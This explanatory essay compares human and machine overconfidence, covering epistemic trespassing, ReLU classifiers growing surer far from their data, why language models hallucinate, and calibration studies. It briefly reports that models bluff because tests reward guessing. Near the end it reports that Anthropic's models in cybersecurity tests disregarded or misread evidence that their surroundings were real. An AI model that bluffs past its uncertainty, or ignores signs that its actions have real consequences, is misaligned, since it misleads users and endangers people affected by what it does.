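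### Experts who judge other fields

Experts who move to another field may still think of themselves as experts, even though they lack the knowledge that made this true in their old field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase for experts who judge questions outside their competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

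Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert who trespasses on another field may lack either or both. Many trespassers don't notice this because judging an answer well takes much the same knowledge as producing a good one. Ballantyne bases this explanation on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know. Luck may explain some of that effect, since some people who score badly on a test were merely unlucky and so look overconfident. The argument about trespassers still holds, because they also have no record of past judgements in the new field to check themselves against.

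Someone judging matters outside their expertise can also apply a familiar skill where it doesn't belong. In a study Ballantyne cites, researchers gave middle school students ordinary problems, but also asked them how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters of the students gave a number. One who added the animals to get 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems.

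Ballantyne thinks trespassing can be justified in three situations:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question. Astronomers needn't study astrology before rejecting its predictions.
- The expert's own evidence settles the question. Ballantyne considers this rare for questions that several fields are still debating.
- The expert's skills carry over. This is probably the most common defence, but the expert still needs the other field's evidence.

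The psychologists who designed experiments on someone else's topic show the limits of the third defence. They applied general methods well but often didn't know which delays to test. Ballantyne recommends that experts learn the other field, keep to narrower questions or work with someone who knows it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which an outsider may find hard to judge.

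### Why some networks become surer as they move away from their data

A classifier with labels only for dogs and cats is in a similar position to the students with the captain's age, because it has to give an answer of the expected kind. It usually turns the score $f_k(x)$ for each label $k$ into a confidence with the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

With two labels, only the difference $d$ between the scores matters, and the confidence in the higher-scoring label is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose the difference is 0.5 times the distance from some starting point near the training data:

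| Distance | Difference in scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |

The network's confidence is almost 100% at a distance of 10, even though it has no training examples there. A network of rectified linear units eventually continues in straight lines, as in the experiments on extrapolating curves, so the difference between two scores keeps growing if their lines have different slopes.

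In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that as an input moves outward in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in some label approaches 100%. The proof requires that no two labels' scores have identical slopes in any region, which the researchers expect of practically any normally trained network. They also note that the result applies directly only to inputs that can grow without limit. Photographs can't, because pixels have a maximum brightness, though networks have also been very confident about some meaningless pictures.

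A standard way to improve calibration is to divide all the scores by a constant, but confidence still approaches 100%, only at a greater distance. Dividing by 2 in the example above would give 62% at distance 2 and 99.3% at distance 20.

Radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Their scores depend on how close an input is to stored training examples and fade to zero far from all of them, so with two labels, confidence falls to 50%. Hein and colleagues also reduced this problem in ordinary networks by training them to spread their confidence evenly over all labels when given images of random noise. In the most thorough version, the training procedure searched near each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident and lowered its confidence there. This also reduced confidence on unrelated kinds of images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the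 same.

High confidence far from the data therefore comes from particular designs and training methods, and other systems that learn from examples can avoid it. The physicians don't seem to have had this problem, since they became slightly less confident on the harder cases. The theorem doesn't cover language models, because their designs include operations that don't produce straight lines.

### What language models learn about their own accuracy

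A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. This training encourages good calibration, because the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model repeatedly gives 90% to one continuation and 10% to the only alternative, but the first is right 75% of the time. Its average loss is 0.65. If it gave 75% and 25% instead, its loss would be 0.56, so training pushes it towards the accurate probabilities.

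Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument formally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests this may be because the models that score answers during this training tend to give higher scores to confident ones.

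A base model's calibration, like its accuracy, is not guaranteed on prompts very unlike its training text. A calibrated model can also make many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, and one mention is often too little to learn it.

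A model could still answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this with the tests they use. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

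Students bluff in exams for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues note that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school as well, where making up a friend's birthday soon leads to embarrassment. They propose telling models how sure they need to be before answering. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should say that it doesn't know.

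Researchers disagree about whether a model's statements of uncertainty reflect how likely it is to be wrong. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that people can monitor their errors and withhold judgement, while language models can do neither and "I'm not sure" is only a string of words. That claim is too strong, because *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the probabilities models assign to words distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and do so better than the confidence the models state. Models therefore contain useful information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't fully convey.

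*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicted other models' success about as well as its own. A model might therefore recognise questions that models generally find hard, but miss a gap in its own training. People also judge partly by how hard a question looks. Testing whether their estimates predict their own success better than other people's would show how much they also know about their own abilities.

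### People and models on the same confidence tasks

In a 2025 study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Trent Cash and colleagues gave people and language models the same tasks, such as predicting American football games and playing a picture-guessing game. Both groups tended to overestimate how well they would do, and they were about equally accurate. When the researchers asked both groups afterwards how well they had done, only the people adjusted their estimates. In Cash's example, someone who expects 18 right answers and gets 15 will typically guess 16 afterwards. Unlike these models, the people seem to have learned something from how the task felt while they were doing it.

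The results varied by task, however. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an earlier poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), reports that ChatGPT was well calibrated on the football predictions and people were slightly underconfident. But sensitivity was low in every group, meaning that confidence did little to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that three models, including the now very old GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, adjusted their confidence to difficulty even less than people do. Telling a model to answer as an expert or a layman also changed its stated confidence in stereotyped ways. The geography quiz had a comparable effect on people by changing how expert they felt.

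Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them newer than those three. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on the hard sets of questions and underconfident on the easy ones, as people are.

To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models then gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability, so lucky or unlucky questions can't create a false hard-easy effect here. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. Models trained to reason step by step did much better over the whole test than ordinary chat models:

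| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Strength of the hard-easy effect | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row shows how many points overconfidence rises when a question becomes one point harder. A value of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, and the oldest Claude model tested scored very close to 1. By a similar calculation, Meyer's physicians would score about 0.84, because their accuracy fell by 49.5 points and their confidence by the equivalent of 8. The tasks are too different to rank physicians against models, but the physicians' confidence was not much more responsive to difficulty than the chat models' was.

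On some tasks, models that use reasoning can still misjudge which questions are hard for them. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam with misleading details added to some questions. They could identify the hardest questions, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely matched how well they did. Among those remaining questions, the misleading details did the most damage on the ones the models had rated easy.

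### Noticing that a situation is abnormal

Experts can often tell when something about a situation is wrong, which is different from being unsure of an answer. They can do this even though no feeling reliably signals that an intuition is wrong. Chess specialists, for example, search more widely when a position comes from outside their favourite openings. This ability depends on knowing what is normal, which may be why true experts are less likely to accept invented terms as real.

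Experts can notice that something is odd and still explain it away. Accident researchers call it a fixation error when someone keeps to their first reading of a situation while evidence against it builds up. An anaesthetist, for example, might blame an alarming measurement on a faulty monitor, then dismiss the next one for the same reason. Similarly, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that during certain cybersecurity tests, its models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real.

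In both examples, the evidence was available but didn't change the interpretation. Measuring how far an input lies from the training data would therefore not be enough to prevent such errors, because the learner must also act on the warning. The causes may still differ. A person in an emergency may be too busy to consider a second explanation, while a model may have learned in training that continuing a task is usually rewarded.

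### Whether the shared overconfidence has a shared cause

Part of the shared pattern probably has a common cause, but we can learn little from it about how people or models think. Michael and colleagues regard regression to the mean as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect in people, and say that models should show the effect too if their confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Any judge whose confidence follows accuracy only loosely will be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, because its confidence changes less between them than its accuracy does.

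Rewards for guessing are a more informative common cause of overconfidence in people and models. Exams encourage students to bluff, and tests with the same scoring rule encourage developers to build models that bluff. This explains why a learner might hide its uncertainty, but not why Meyer's physicians were so confident, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate on a ten-point scale.

Other causes of overconfidence apply mainly to people or mainly to networks. The linear extrapolation that drives some classifiers towards 100% confidence has no known counterpart in people. Self-image leads people to claim knowledge they lack, while a model told that it is an expert may only imitate how experts talk. Similar overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that people and networks share a limit.

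People and models can also become better calibrated. Weather forecasters did so with years of quick feedback, and the reasoning models were close to calibrated on questions about age at death, a subject with plentiful published statistics. Neither result shows what would happen in unfamiliar conditions, where past feedback may no longer apply. Most of these studies varied the difficulty of the questions rather than their familiarity, so they can't show whether people or models are quicker to notice when conditions are unfamiliar.
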